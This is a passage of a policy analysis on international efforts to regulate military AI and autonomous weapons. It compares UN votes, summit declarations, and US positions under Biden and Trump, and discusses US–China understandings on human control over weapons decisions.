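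Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the countries that opposed regulation. But none of the three blocked the decision to hold further talks, three weeks after voting against negotiations in New York. They may have preferred a slow process that they could influence to one run by other governments elsewhere. The two years of talks end in late 2028, around the time Americans elect Trump's successor.

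### Summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also met outside the UN at a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The summits' declarations are voluntary, so a government gives up even less by endorsing one than by voting for a UN resolution.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
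| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | No | No |

Britain, France, Germany and South Korea endorsed the 2026 declaration. The Netherlands also signed, although its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves if their adversaries would not do the same. Officials who see the problem the same way can evidently reach different decisions about a voluntary text, perhaps because governments give up so little by signing it.

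The fall in endorsements is too large to blame on the United States alone. Some governments may have withheld their endorsement to avoid appearing to take sides while relations between Washington and Europe were tense. China's support ended in 2024, when Biden was still president and China's leader had not changed.

### What changed with the administration

American rivalry with China continued from Biden to Trump, so rivalry alone cannot explain positions that changed when the presidency did.

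| Question | Biden administration | Trump administration since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | For | Against |
| UN resolution on military AI | For | Against |
| Summit declarations | Endorsed | Did not endorse in 2026 |
| A binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposed | Opposed |
| Understandings with China on human control | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Yes, on military decisions, by Bessent's account |

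The first three rows concern non-binding texts, which Biden's officials were willing to support and Trump's were not. Neither administration supported a treaty that might have stopped the United States from building a weapon.

Other things changed along with the president. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released a model that made the American lead look smaller. American officials may therefore have become more worried about China just as a new party took over. The votes of Japan and South Korea count against this explanation, since their governments could see the same model. The war with Iran came too late to explain the votes of 2025, but it may have hardened the American position in 2026.

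The United States probably changed its votes on military AI because the new administration treated international rules differently in general. Party also made less difference to policy than to the votes, since neither administration would accept binding limits.

### Agreements between the rivals

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the China–US AI dialogue in its statement. The American side also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent described, followed two months later.

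Leaders of both American parties have therefore combined the belief that the AI race must be won with an understanding about human control. This fits a Stag Hunt in which each side expects the other to hold back. It also fits the simpler explanation that no leader wants to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and that Biden and Xi each promised something they would have done anyway.

The Shenzhen understanding could be more demanding, because both countries' armed forces are developing autonomous weapons. But it is not in writing, and neither government has announced a way to check the other's compliance. A commitment to give up a particular weapon, with inspections, would be much stronger evidence that officials who want to win the race will accept limits that require real sacrifice.
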